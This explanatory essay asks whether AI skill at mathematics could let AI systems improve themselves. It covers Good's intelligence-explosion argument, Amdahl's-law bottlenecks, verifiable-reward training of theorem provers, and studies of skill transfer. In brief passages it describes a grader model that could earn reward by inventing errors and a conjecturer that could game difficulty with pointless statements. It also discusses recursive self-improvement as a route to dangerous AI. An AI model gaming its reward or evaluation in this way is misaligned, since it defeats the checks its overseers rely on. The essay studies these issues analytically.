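# Whether mathematical skill could let AI systems improve themselves, and what would limit the feedback loop

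## Why mathematics is thought to matter for AI self-improvement

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics during 2026. In May an internal model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number of pairs to grow barely faster than n, but the model constructed arrangements in which the number grows as a fixed power of n greater than 1. Nine mathematicians verified a shorter version of the proof and presented it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). On September 8 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which proves that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's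 *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge had worked on the proof with Claude, Anthropic's model.

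These advances came quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that in July 2025 the best models could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In February 2026 they solved over half of ten research-level questions that mathematicians had picked because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. Forecasters did not expect the results that followed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that a panel of experienced forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, which include Navier–Stokes and Riemann, would be solved by the end of the year.

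Some people read these results as a sign that AI will soon build better AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for many years, called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams thinks that view may be right but could also be totally wrong, because the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Models could then prove the hardest theorems and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

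### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good described how machines might improve machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), long before any system could attempt it. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

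Good's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the machine is skilled at designing machines, which follows from his definition because it covers every intellectual activity. A system that surpasses people at mathematics and little else doesn't meet that definition, so anyone applying the argument to such a system has to show that mathematical skill comes with skill at building AI. The second assumption is that each better machine would be able to make the next improvement. If improvements get harder faster than the machines get better, progress continues but slows, and there is no intelligence explosion.

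Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for a process in which an AI system helps build a better system, which is then better at building the next one. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others reserve it for full autonomy. Programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, so under the looser definition the process began years ago. The stricter definition had not been met by September 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development. "Led" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people still supervised.

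*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from an open-ended process that also rewrites the standard and the methods used to improve. Nearly all the papers surveyed study bounded self-refinement. Good's intelligence explosion would need something closer to the open-ended process.

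The feedback loop has four steps: capability, research, training and new capability. A company starts with a model that can do certain things, often one it has not released. Staff then use the model for research, having it write code for experiments, find bugs, analyse results and create practice environments for its successor. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, mentions an employee of a leading AI company who had used internal tools to generate about a thousand such environments, far more than one person could have made without them. During training, the company puts the useful findings into the next model, as better data, a better algorithm or code that gets more out of the same chips. The new model has new capabilities and is used for the next round of research.

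The feedback loop works only if each new model is better at the research used to develop the next one. A model that improves only at geometry does not speed up that research.

### The case for mathematics as the key ability

In mathematics, unlike in most subjects, a computer can decide whether a finished argument is right. Proof assistants such as Lean do this by verifying every step of a proof written in a formal language. In an extreme case, Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Williams thinks that is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers certified the proof within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly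 the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. None of this required anyone to understand the argument, and mathematicians are still working out which new ideas it contains.

*A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2020), a paper from Google, made an early case for building general AI on this property. It proposed systems that translate mathematics from ordinary language into a form that a machine can verify, ideally learning from raw text with very little human help. The idea is appealing partly because people have written far more mathematics in prose than in formal languages, so a good translator would produce a large supply of exercises that can be marked automatically. It is also appealing because translation is hard.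 Human authors skip steps, and a system must be able to reason to fill them in.

Szegedy argued that this path could lead to general-purpose reasoning "in all domains of mathematics and computer science", with writing software as an obvious use. That is much narrower than the "general artificial intelligence" in the title. It includes programs, which a machine can test much as it tests proofs, but excludes most of what people do at work. The ambition has since grown. In the 2025 TWIML AI podcast episode *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy, by then chief scientist at the start-up Morph Labs, described formal mathematics as a source of verifiable data for training models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields.

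The connection between mathematics and powerful AI drew wide public attention in November 2023, when OpenAI dismissed and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters reported that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they believed could threaten humanity, and that some people at the company saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough towards general AI. Q* could reportedly solve mathematics problems at about grade-school level. Reuters could not confirm what the system could do, and The Verge soon cited a source who denied that the board had received such a letter.

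The episode is weak evidence about any particular system, but it does show what researchers were looking for. Language models of the time wrote fluent text by predicting the next word, and fluent text can be wrong. A sum has one right answer, so a model that reliably finds it seems to be doing something more like reasoning. By late 2026 Millennium problems had replaced sums, but people still inferred general ability from mathematical ability.

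Several companies now base their business on AI for mathematics. Harmonic's stated goal is "mathematical superintelligence", and Quanta Magazine names it alongside Axiom Math, Math Inc. and Logical Intelligence among the start-ups drawing mathematicians out of universities. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, attributed the corporate interest to a belief that general intelligence will come from combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. The belief is plausible, but the investment is not evidence for it.

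### Four versions of the claim

People make different claims about how mathematics relates to self-improving AI, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

Some people think mathematics matters because the skill itself carries over to other work. A model that has learned to prove theorems has had to keep track of long arguments, notice contradictions and give up on approaches that fail, and it might do the same when writing software or designing experiments. Researchers call this transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks the model was not trained on. For this argument to hold, training on mathematics has to improve performance on other kinds of work by enough to matter for AI research. A model being good at both mathematics and programming does not show this, because its developer will have trained it on both.

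The training method could carry over to other fields even if mathematical skill does not. Developers let a model attempt mathematics problems and reward it when an automatic checker accepts the answer, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems this way, with Lean as the checker. With a good enough checker for another field, developers could use the method there without any mathematics. For this to work in AI research, such checkers must exist for the tasks involved, or developers must be able to build them. Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They find that models trained on their own output improve where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and do worse where they are not. They also rank checks from formal verifiers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find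 that self-improvement is stronger with higher-ranked checks.

A more literal version of the argument is that proofs and algorithms improve AI directly. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, so a faster way to do them would make every later model cheaper. This has already happened on some scale. Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that use language models to search for programs, as having found algorithms that feed back into AI infrastructure. For the effect to be large, the new mathematics has to concern operations that account for much of the cost, and the gain has to appear at the sizes that real computers handle. Famous theorems often don't meet these conditions. In the version of the unit distance proof by Alon and colleagues, the explicit construction raises the exponent from 1 to about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This refutes Erdős's conjecture,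 but the difference is far too small to notice in any set of points that a computer could store. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is limited for a different reason. Most mathematicians have assumed for decades that the hypothesis is true, so certainty in itself changes little for an engineer.

The last argument is a forecast by analogy. Models went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in November 2026 that AI research may be next, because it also consists largely of thinking and writing code. The analogy holds only if AI research resembles mathematics in the respects that made mathematics easy to automate. One difference is that Erdős, Riemann and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the Millennium problems, had supplied the questions long before any model answered them. An AI company has to decide for itself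 what is worth trying, and Chen and colleagues identify this choice of direction as the bottleneck that keeps people in the loop. They argue that part of it is a problem of checking, which better checkers might solve. Better checkers do not help with the rest, which is choosing what deserves to be evaluated.

One of these versions can be true even if another is false. For instance, AI companies might automate their own research by training models on research tasks, even if learning to prove theorems didn't improve any other skill.

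### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

Whichever version is right, AI will speed up some parts of research before others. The parts that nobody can speed up, called bottlenecks, will then limit the speed of the whole. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this effect for computers in 1967, and the same arithmetic applies to any fixed amount of work whose parts must be done one after another.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share f of that time goes to work that becomes s times faster. The remaining work still takes 1 − f. The faster work now takes f/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

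speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In a research project where half the time goes to writing code, f = 0.5. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8. If AI makes the coding instant, f/s falls to zero and the speed-up is 1/0.5 = 2, which is the most any coding model can achieve unless the other half of the work also gets faster.

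| Share of the work that gets faster (f) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The right-hand column depends only on how much work is left over. Anthropic's figure of 26% gives a rough sense of the effect, although it measures the share of tasks Claude leads rather than the time they take. If 26% of working time were eliminated and the rest stayed the same, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

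For mathematics, f depends on how mathematical skill helps AI research. If it helps only through new theorems and algorithms, f is the share of research spent looking for them, which is probably small. If the skill also transfers to programming and the design of experiments, f could cover most of researchers' working time, but chip speed would still limit how quickly training runs finish.

The formula treats f as fixed, and much of the disagreement about self-improvement is about whether it would be. Toner and colleagues found that participants at their workshop held several views. In what they call the Amdahl's law model, AI takes over coding and running experiments but cannot devise new research programmes or operate data centres, and progress stays at a pace that people can manage. Others expected early gains to speed up the automation of the remaining work, so that f rises towards 1 and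 each bottleneck is overcome soon after it appears. In the "expanding pie" model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, and people remain central even while research moves very fast.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can show in advance whether progress will be fast or slow. People who expect slow progress can always reply that the tasks AI has mastered so far were unusually easy to specify and assess. Mathematical proof fits that description about as well as any work does, because the questions are ready-made and software can check the answers.

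## How AI systems train themselves on mathematics

Training a model on mathematics with verifiable rewards is a loop with four parts. A source supplies problems. A solver, which is the model in training, attempts each problem many times. A checker accepts or rejects each attempt, and an update adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The improved solver then returns to the problems and can solve some that it failed before.

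### The update rule

Let x be a problem, y an attempt at it, and π_θ(y | x) the probability that the model writes y when given x. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The checker returns a reward r, which is 1 if it accepts the attempt and 0 if it does not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal of this kind of training as maximising the average reward:

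J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

E is the average over problems and attempts, so J is just the share of attempts that succeed. One way to raise it is to follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

The factor ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction that makes attempt y more likely. Multiplying by r keeps this term for accepted attempts and sets it to zero for rejected ones. Developers usually subtract a baseline from r, such as the average reward on the same problem. If a solver gets 2 of 10 attempts right, the baseline is 0.2. Each success then counts for +0.8 and each failure for −0.2, so failures also become less likely. If all ten attempts fail or all ten succeed, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

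Expert iteration is a simpler method that needs no reward calculations. Developers collect the accepted attempts and retrain the model to reproduce them by maximising the sum of log π_θ(y | x) over those attempts. The gradient of this sum has the same form as the policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0, so the two methods update the model's parameters in much the same direction.

Both methods depend on finding at least one success, and a weak solver can do that if it tries often enough. Suppose a solver succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on some problem. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is (0.999)^1000, about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is

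1 − (0.999)^1000 ≈ 63%

If training on that success, and on successes at similar problems, raises the rate to one in 500, the chance goes up to 86%. At a rate of one in 100, it is above 99.9%.

This arithmetic is useful only if the checker can pick out the one correct attempt from the 999 wrong ones. A checker that wrongly accepted 1% of bad attempts would let through about ten bad proofs for each good one, and training would mostly reinforce mistakes. With an exact checker such as a proof assistant, every accepted attempt is a correct proof that the model can train on, however poor the solver is.

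### Where the problems come from

Few problems are written in formal languages, so the designers of these systems have had to find or make more. An early success came in plane geometry with AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that Trinh, Wu and colleagues described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). The team generated nearly a billion random geometric set-ups and used a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules, to derive what followed from each. They traced each conclusion back to the premises it needed, which gave them 100 million distinct theorems with proofs for the system to learn from.

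About 9% of those proofs used a point that the theorem's statement did not mention. Adding such a point is often the hard step in a geometry problem, and a deduction engine cannot do it alone. The team trained a language model to suggest the points and left the rest of the proof to the engine. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the same engine with human-written rules of thumb solved 18. A version trained on a fifth of the theorems still solved 21, so more data helped but with diminishing returns.

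AlphaGeometry trained on theorems that a symbolic deduction engine generated in one batch. It did not train in a loop, because the solver's own successes never became training data. The approach also depended on having such an engine for the subject. Even within geometry, the system's language could express only three quarters of the olympiad problems the team considered.

AlphaProof, from the same company, runs the full loop on algebra, number theory and other subjects. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, or about 80 per problem. Many translations may have changed the original meaning, but this did little harm because the solver could still try to prove or disprove the altered statements,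 and Lean could check either result.

The solver first trained on 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs. In the main phase it searched through trees of possible proof steps, with Lean carrying out each step. The solver lost one point for each step instead of receiving a simple 1 or 0, so short proofs scored better than long ones. This phase took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

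For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs a second training loop on the problem itself. It generates variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on those before trying the original again. On past olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes on one chip per problem, 43.7% with twelve hours, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of training on variants of each problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, taking two to three days on each. It solved neither of the problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

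### Where the loop stalls

A problem that the solver never solves contributes nothing to the update. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports that at one point in training, the solver made 2.5 million attempts at 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and 131 of the attempts, about one in 19,000, were correct. Retraining on those 131 proofs had almost no effect, so ordinary expert iteration stopped improving. In an earlier system that the paper discusses, 98.5% of the computing power spent on attempts produced no proof.

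Dong and Ma's remedy was to have the model invent easier problems. STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) uses one model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer takes a theorem that the model has already proved and proposes a related statement, and the prover attempts each conjecture 32 times. The conjecturer is then trained on conjectures that the prover proved in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them. This keeps the problems just within the prover's reach, and they get harder as it improves. The prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures, so it had far more successes to learn from.

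After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier result. The score is better than it looks because some of the statements can't be proved. Dong and Ma inspected 20 that STP had failed to prove and found that 13 were unprovable, often because an assumption was missing. They estimated that even a perfect prover could prove only 39% to 69% of the collection.

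*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without human-written problems. The model invents small programming puzzles, each consisting of a program, an input and an output. It then tries to work out one of the three from the other two, and Python runs the program to check the answer. The model's reward for inventing a puzzle depends on s, the fraction of attempts that solve it. The reward is 1 − s if some attempts succeed and others fail, and zero if all succeed or all fail. A puzzle solved in one attempt out of ten therefore gets a reward of 0.9.

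Training on these puzzles raised a 7-billion-weight model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9 to 39.1, though it had practised no mathematics problems. The improvement was 7.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 15.2 for the one with 7 billion and 22.8 for one with 14 billion. If that pattern continued, better models would gain more from teaching themselves, as a feedback loop requires, but three small models are weak evidence. Training on human problems still produced better results. Another team had trained the same 7-billion-weight model on 484,000 curated problems in mathematics and coding, and it averaged 45.8. The "zero" in the title also doesn't count the model's original training, which used a vast amount of human writing and code.

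An invented problem can be solvable and hard but still pointless. A model rewarded for difficult conjectures can earn the reward by writing long, ugly statements. Dong and Ma therefore discarded the 20% of conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of their statements. They also favoured conjectures that resembled the unproved human statements, because the model might otherwise have settled on one narrow kind of problem. Some odd conjectures still got through, including one in the final round that xⁿ − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1 when divided by x − 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is true but pointless.

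Nothing in the loop corrects this, because a proof assistant accepts trivial and important theorems alike. Dong and Ma's filters are guesses about what is worth proving, and they rely on a collection of problems that people had already chosen. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) presents a system that proposes and proves its own conjectures. The system rediscovered one research-level theorem, but the paper leaves finding deeper and more insightful conjectures to future work. Hubert and colleagues likewise describe mathematical taste as an open research question. They add that research requires new concepts as well as solutions, whereas AlphaProof works with a fixed library of concepts.

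The success of self-play in games such as Go does not show that more computing power will remove these difficulties, because Go has a fixed aim and an opponent who punishes pointless moves. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) notes that existing theory mostly covers contests of that kind, whereas a conjecturer and a prover cooperate. Such a pair will not necessarily enlarge the set of theorems it can prove, and the paper tries to work out when it can.

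### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians write most proofs in prose, which Lean cannot check. Developers long avoided this difficulty by using problems with known numerical answers and checking the model's answers against them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and that many proof problems have no numerical answer to check. Their team at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs instead.

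Mathematicians first graded a sample of proofs that a model had written for contest problems. They gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Researchers then trained a grader with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the grader's mark and s is the expert's. The grader could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while citing errors that did not exist. To prevent this, the researchers used a second model to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the mark.

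The solver then trained against the grader. Its reward weighted the quality of the proof at 0.76 and the accuracy of the solver's self-assessment at 0.24. Self-assessment mattered because earlier versions tended to rate their proofs as correct even when the grader easily found flaws.

As the solver improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them, so the team automated the grading. The grader examined each proof many times, the second model voted on whether each reported flaw was genuine, and a proof with no confirmed flaws got full marks. The models did all the grading in the last two rounds of training, and spot checks showed that their marks agreed well with expert judgement.

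DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded those final proofs, but the training relies on the system's own grading, which can be wrong in ways that a proof assistant cannot.

None of these systems trained itself from nothing:

| System | What people supplied | Checker |
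|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Deduction rules for plane geometry | Deduction engine |
| AlphaProof | Text and code, steps from human proofs, a million problems | Lean |
| STP | A pretrained model, proof libraries, 89,000 statements | Lean or Isabelle, another proof assistant |
| Absolute Zero | A pretrained model and one trivial example program | Python |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A pretrained model, 17,503 contest problems, expert grades | Trained grader |

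OpenAI also used ordinary language for the 2025 olympiad, where its model solved five problems. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown said they had avoided Lean because they wanted methods that would work outside mathematics. Wei said people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalise. The team used reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, let the model think for hours instead of seconds, and ran many agents in parallel. They did not explain how they rewarded the model when no exact checker existed, the detail that would matter most for the feedback loop.

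The model used a lot of computing power on the sixth problem, and its final output was that it had no answer. Hsu was pleased that it hadn't made one up. Brown agreed that posing good problems was still hard for these models but saw no fundamental barrier. Wei thought the Millennium problems were "still very far away". OpenAI's own Navier–Stokes proof came out the following September.

By 2026 the formal and informal approaches had largely merged. Claude is a general-purpose model, yet the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that it helped to write is in Lean. Searches have also grown, to the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. In the basic loop a rejected attempt earns only a zero, but some systems now use the checker's feedback during an attempt, which can help the model find the next step. FriendliAI's *OProver 8B*, a page about an open family of theorem provers, describes models that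 learn to read Lean's error messages, repair a failed proof and look up relevant earlier proofs. Each round of training adds newly verified proofs to the collection they search. Without the error messages, the larger model's scores fell by 4.9 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

The loop rewards only what the solver can already produce, so it might make a model more reliable without making it capable of anything new. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with versions of the same models that had gone through reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

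The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Training had made the model more likely to use approaches that usually worked, but it no longer used some of the unusual ones.

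Lucky guesses might explain this, since a wrong argument can lead to the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school-level questions, at least one attempt contained a valid argument. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models and that training had only made it easier to draw out. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did add new patterns of reasoning, but the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from.

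If the finding held generally, repeated rounds of the loop would make a solver faster and more dependable, but only on problems the base model could already solve by luck. Any further progress would need a better base model. Yue and colleagues, however, limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might do better.

Other researchers think the training does create skills. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) cites a conference paper of the same year, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, which argues that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. Suppose, for example, that a proof needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises each step to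 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. Training only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the base model would not have produced the finished proof.

The theorem provers also provide evidence against a general ceiling. With 3,200 attempts per problem on a benchmark of high-school mathematics, Dong and Ma's starting model proved 53.3% of the problems and their final STP model proved 65.0%. A version that left the benchmark's practice problems out of its self-play still proved 61.1%. By Yue and colleagues' account, the base model should have caught up long before 3,200 attempts. AlphaProof shows a similar pattern. Its final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, and earlier versions did not reach that rate even with vastly more steps.

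The supply of problems may explain the difference. The main mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained on two fixed sets of school and contest questions, while AlphaProof had 80 million statements and STP kept generating new ones at the limit of its ability. On this evidence, short training on a fixed set mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while long training on increasingly difficult problems can enable it to solve new ones. The open problems solved in 2026 are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it, because a finished proof does not show how much came from the base model, the later training or the search.

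### Is formal mathematics an "ignition domain"?

In *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) makes the boldest theoretical claim for the loop, that formal mathematics is a natural "ignition domain" for recursive self-improvement. The paper's theorem, however, is about benchmarks. It states that for any benchmark and any margin of error, there is a benchmark of mathematics and coding tasks that gives every model in a chosen class the same score as the original, to within that margin.

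The theorem requires that, for each task, some finite list of answers covers nearly everything the models would write, which is true whenever answers have a maximum length. It also requires that a small change in the pattern of scores makes only a small change in a model's overall rating. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the way the proof uses them is a problem. Chojecki counts "submit source code that exactly matches this string" as a coding task. A coding benchmark can then imitate any other benchmark by including one such task for every possible answer, weighted by the mark the original would give. A poetry test, for example, becomes a list of all possible poems with their marks.

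Such a list would be impossible to make. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of just 100 tokens, and someone would first have to mark each one by the original standard. The theorem therefore gives no practical way to replace a hard-to-mark subject with an easy one, and it does not imply that a model trained on code would learn to write poems. Mathematics isn't needed for the proof. Chojecki shows that mathematics alone fails, because a proof assistant gives zero to everything that is not a proof, so good and bad poems get the same score.

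The case for ignition comes from a separate argument about noise. A model's marks vary because it writes different answers each time and because markers may disagree about the same answer. A proof assistant removes the disagreement, since it always returns the same result for the same proof. In Chojecki's framework, less noise makes it easier for an update to improve the model on average. This is a sound explanation of why the loop works better in mathematics than in fields such as essay writing.

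Chojecki's condition for improvement requires both that the loop keep going and that the solver's attempts carry enough signal. Dong and Ma recorded 131 successes in 2.5 million attempts, so that signal almost vanished even with an exact checker. The argument also assumes an ideal proof assistant that never runs out of time. Dong and Ma stopped Lean after 200 seconds per proof, so a correct proof that took longer to check counted as a failure.

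Chojecki says the argument explains the success of AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry and DeepSeekMath-V2. AlphaProof fits the argument well, but AlphaGeometry did not learn from its own attempts. DeepSeekMath-V2 improved with a fallible grader and no proof assistant, so an exact checker is evidently not essential. Chojecki's equations also describe improvement at formal mathematics, and none of the paper's assumptions link that to skill at building AI.

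## Whether training on mathematics improves other abilities

To find out whether mathematical training also makes a model better at other work, researchers usually train a base model only on mathematics and give it the same tests of other skills before and after. Any change in its coding or science scores must come from the training, though not necessarily from the mathematics. Academic teams run these experiments on small open models, mostly with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and train them on at most a few tens of thousands of problems.

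### Reinforcement learning and imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with more than 20 open models that developers had already tuned for reasoning. They compared each with its base model on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as coding, science and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions. For each test they calculated the relative gain, (after − before) / before, and averaged the gains within each group. Their Transferability Index is

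TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

A positive index means other skills improved along with mathematics, and a negative one means they got worse. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics did not carry the improvement over to other subjects. The training method predicted the result better than the model's size or architecture did, and models trained with reinforcement learning had higher indices than those trained to imitate worked solutions.

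The 20 models differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. For the imitation version, a larger model wrote solutions, the team kept those with correct final answers, and the base model learned to reproduce them. The reinforcement learning version wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

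Both versions became far better at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students, the base model scored 13.0%, the imitation version 52.0% and the reinforcement learning version 55.7%. Reinforcement learning also raised the coding score from 29.7% to 40.6%, but imitation lowered it to 21.9%. Imitation cut the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged.

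Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because it adjusts how often the model writes things it can already write, whereas imitation pulls it towards another model's style. Huan and colleagues looked for tokens in each version's output that the base model would have ranked differently. In a resignation email, they found 14 such tokens from the reinforcement learning version and 158 from the imitation version. The 158 included many repetitions of "wait" and "maybe", which are useful for working through a mathematics problem but not in a short email.

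*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same base model and collection of problems. The table gives both teams' scores as percentages.

| Test | Huan: base | Huan: imitation | Huan: reinforcement | Cheng: base | Cheng: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | 14.3 | 33.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 35.3 |
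| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 66.1 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 53.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 59.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 29.1 |

Both teams found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved coding, science and planning. Their results differ on following instructions and spotting invented facts, where Huan and colleagues measured small gains and Cheng and colleagues measured losses of more than six points. In the second study, imitation again harmed a broad range of abilities, though it scored higher than reinforcement learning on the AIME and GPQA.

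Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, on the same problems. Its coding score barely changed on one benchmark and fell by 3.4 points on another, and its GPQA score fell by 2.2 points. But Gemma had gained only 2.5 points on the 2024 AIME, so it had little improvement to transfer.

### Gains that come from the test

The planning row of the table shows that these scores can be misleading. Both teams tested the same base model on the same benchmark, but one got 10.7% and the other got 54.3%. A difference that large has to come from how they ran the test, such as how the marking program extracts the answer from the model's text. Most of the 55-point planning gain in the first study is therefore weak evidence of better planning. The gain also dominates the index, because dividing by a starting score of 10.7 makes the relative gain very large. Without this test, the reinforcement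 learning version's index for other reasoning tasks would fall from about 80 to about 15.

Base models often lose marks because they have had little practice at answering in a fixed format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes one that scored only 13% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, largely because it did not follow the answer template. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematical training raised a model's GPQA score from 10.7% to 19.6%. Both scores are below the 25% or so expected from guessing, since GPQA questions have four options. The model was evidently failing to give usable answers much of the time, and some of the gain may only mean that it failed less often.

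On one test, training on mathematics improved a model's reasoning, not just the format of its answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, sorted the mistakes that a 4-billion-weight model made on MATH-500. Before training, only 1.8% of its answers had sound reasoning in the wrong format. Training cut the share with faulty reasoning from 26.6% to 19.6%.

### Which skills improve

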